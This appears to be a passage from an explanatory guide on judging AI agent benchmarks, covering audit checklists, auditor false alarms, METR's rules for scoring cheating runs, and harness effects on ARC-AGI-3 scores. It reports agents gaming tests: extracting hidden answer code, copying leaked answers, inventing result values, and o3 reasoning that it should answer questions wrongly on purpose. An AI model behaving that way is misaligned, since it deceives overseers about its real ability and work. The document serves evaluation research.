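| Task validity | An automatic solver can complete the task | The key requires a room that the search never returns |
| Outcome validity | The key includes every correct result | Rooms 9 and 14 both suit the guest, but only room 9 passes |
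| Outcome validity | The grader also looks at unrelated records | The agent cancels someone else's booking and passes |
| Reporting | The results include uncertainty and baselines | The report gives one percentage and no score for an agent that does nothing |

Applying the checklist to ten popular benchmarks revealed flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and gaps in reporting in all ten. Completing the checklist can show which gaps remain in a benchmark, even if it doesn't remove them all. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) used it for a test in which agents try to improve published machine-learning methods, and named the lack of a human-researcher baseline as the test's main shortcoming.

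### Letting models audit the test

Going through a checklist by hand for every new benchmark and revision takes time. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) therefore pairs a newer checklist with BenchJack, an agent that searches a benchmark for ways to score points without doing the tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, which uses language models to look for contradictions between a benchmark's components. BenchGuard found 12 problems in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators confirmed. It also found 83.3% of the problems that experts had identified in a set of 50 biology tasks, and a full audit cost less than $15.

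That 83.3% doesn't reflect false alarms, which can be frequent. When Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5 audit the 50 airline tasks, it caught 23 of the 25 faulty ones but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged nine.

If a judge flags a share *s* of faulty tasks and a share *f* of sound ones, and the true share of faulty tasks is *p*, then

share flagged = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

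so

*p* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For GPT-5, *s* is 0.92 and *f* is 0.48. If it flagged 60% of the tasks in a new benchmark, the formula would give a true share of only about 27%. This estimate is rough because the error rates come from 50 tasks and may differ on other tasks. The auditor's list is best used to decide which tasks a person should read first. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) tries to limit false alarms by telling its auditor to report nothing if a task is fair and the agent simply made a mistake.

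### Three ways to score cheating

METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In its June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon under three rules.

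| Rule for cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes about ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | The agent would have failed without cheating |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | It would have succeeded as often as in its honest runs |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | It would have succeeded without cheating |

Suppose an agent attempts one long task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester leaves out the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

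Leaving out the runs where an agent cheated can overstate its ability, because it may cheat mostly when it can't make progress honestly. In METR's case, this rule also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which helps explain the very wide interval.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is right for someone who needs work done within the rules, but it can understate the ability of an agent that takes shortcuts on tasks it could have done properly. METR trusted none of the three figures, so it relied on other evidence, including scores that OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of competing models.

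Closing the loophole and rerunning the affected tasks is better than changing how the runs are scored, because no scoring rule can show what the agent would have done without the loophole. METR suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so a tester should keep the wording the same when comparing models.

Agents can also take shortcuts that are less deliberate than breaking into hidden code. Kirgis and colleagues list web agents that came across a benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers, and coding agents that found the finished fix in a project's version history. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an agent was supposed to reproduce a scientific result by running code. When the script gave errors, the agent typed invented values into the file instead.

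In a memory or recovery test, the agent could gain most by reading the schedule of planned faults. If it knows which tool will fail and when, it has no surprise to recover from. A tester should keep that schedule and the expected database state on a machine the agent can't reach, then check a sample of passing runs for shortcuts, since shortcuts in failed runs don't inflate the score.

### Does keeping context belong to the model or the harness?

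The harness can matter more than the model's reasoning setting. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the agent must work out the rules and goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's September 2026 scores with two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories.

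| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With its context preserved, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the standard harness. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less, probably because the model didn't have to work out each game again after every action.

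OpenAI had argued for such a harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action and cut the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When the reasoning was kept and summaries replaced the cuts, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support its main point.

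Many reports then compared scores from the two different harnesses, including TNW's own, according to its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. They set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every model the same interface and makes the model decide what to write down. OpenAI argues that its models were trained with access to their earlier reasoning and that its products keep that reasoning, so a harness that deletes it tests a setup that users don't get.

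There is a case for both the standard harness and the provider's own, because they measure different things. The standard harness tests whether a model can keep its own record, just as an agent must note that room 31 is unsuitable for the guest. But it doesn't affect all models equally, since a model trained to rely on its past reasoning does worse when the harness deletes it. The provider's harness is a better guide for someone who will use that whole system, but its score shouldn't count as evidence about the model alone.

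To compare models, a tester should run each one in more than one harness. If the models rank in the same order each time, the differences in their scores probably come from the models rather than the harness. In ShellBench, models change rank between harnesses, so there is no single ranking to report.

### Errors by simulated users, judges and servers

Small error rates add up over a conversation. The reviews of ThinkingBox-Bench suggest that about 3% of the simulated user's replies contain an error that matters. At that rate, roughly 14% of runs with five replies would contain at least one such error (1 − 0.97⁵).

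Some of τ-bench's faulty airline tasks fail in this way. Kirgis and colleagues describe simulated customers who mixed up the direction of a flight, booked a new flight unexpectedly, or cancelled a booking instead of asking for a certificate. An agent that followed their instructions then left the database in the wrong state. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts such tests to Southeast Asian languages, uses a language model to label the simulated user's errors separately from the agent's. A tester can then repeat the affected runs. Deleting them could favour agents whose style of conversation confuses the simulated user.

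A language model that grades answers needs a similar check against human graders. WebArena used one for some answers without first measuring its accuracy, and it accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". According to Zhu and colleagues, this error and loose text matching together raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard, because annotators disagree. In *CUADebug* (2026), two annotators examined 204 failed runs on computer tasks. Before discussing the runs, they chose the same root-cause step in 85.8% of cases and the same broad category in 94.6%. A judge that matches one annotator's choice of step 86% of the time may therefore be about as good as another person, but 86% on broad categories would be below the agreement between people.

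Faults in the test's software can look like failures of the agent. Kirgis and colleagues mention that installing missing software packages raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10%, and that a scoring bug lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on another test by 16%.

Unplanned faults are especially harmful in a recovery test because they also affect the runs that are supposed to be fault-free. If the hotel's search server goes down during those runs, the planned faults will seem to do less harm than they do. The tester should log every tool error, compare the log with the planned faults, and repeat any run that had an unplanned error. Running a known correct solution before and after each batch is an easy way to detect a broken server.

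### Realism and ageing

A test without errors can still be a poor guide to real work. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their injected faults cover only some of the changes that agents face in use. On the 26 sound airline tasks, seven of the 13 agents on Princeton's leaderboard had a perfect score of 1 for robustness to faults, so the score can't distinguish between them. It is also weak evidence of how they would handle a silent error in a real booking system. An operator could make the faults more realistic by replaying failures from its own logs in a copy of the system.

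Real customers are also less cooperative than most simulated ones. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores on the airline test, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

Software repair allows a more direct comparison between a test and real use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems graded by automated tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed, often because the code was hard to read or broke the project's conventions. Similarly, a hotel agent might make the right booking but send the guest a confusing message. The rejection rate for code can't be applied to hotels, but a hotel could run the same kind of study by having its staff review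 a sample of passing runs.

Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Kirgis and colleagues describe Apollo Research's tests of o3, in which the model reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some incorrectly. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. An agent might recognise that a hotel is simulated because it has only 98 rows of data and its date never changes.

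A tester can search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested, or run the same task with and without obvious clues that it is a test and compare the results. Finding no such remarks is weak evidence that the agent didn't recognize the test. METR warns that if future models misbehave less in tests, they may only have learned to avoid detection.

Tests also get worse over time. In OSWorld, website changes broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, lowering one agent's success rate on those 46 by 28 percentage points. Answers can also leak through public solutions or training data. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that an agent can legitimately score only about 70% on the original airline tasks because of errors in them. A score of 90% would be suspicious because the agent would have to reproduce many wrong answers. New private tasks are the best check for leaks, provided they are as difficult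 as the old ones.

Finally, agents can become too capable for a test to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated at 99.9%, only weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the standard harness. A later model could hardly score higher, even if it were much better at keeping context. METR's suite has too few long tasks to test the most capable agents well. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. In both cases, new and harder tasks would be more useful than rerunning the old ones.

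### Before trusting a published score

- Look for a list of known faulty tasks, and find out whether the score includes them.
- Find the score of an agent that does nothing. If there isn't one, count the tasks whose correct result is an unchanged database.
- Check who read the passing runs and how they scored cheating.
- Compare two models only if both ran in the same harness, with the same limits on actions and tokens.
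- Look for the number of runs per task and a margin of error that allows for repeated tasks.
- Ask how often people agreed with the judge, and how often the simulated user made mistakes.
- In a recovery test, check how many runs met the planned fault, and how many met one that nobody planned.
- Read ten runs, five passes and five failures. If the verdict on even one of them is wrong, read more before using the score.
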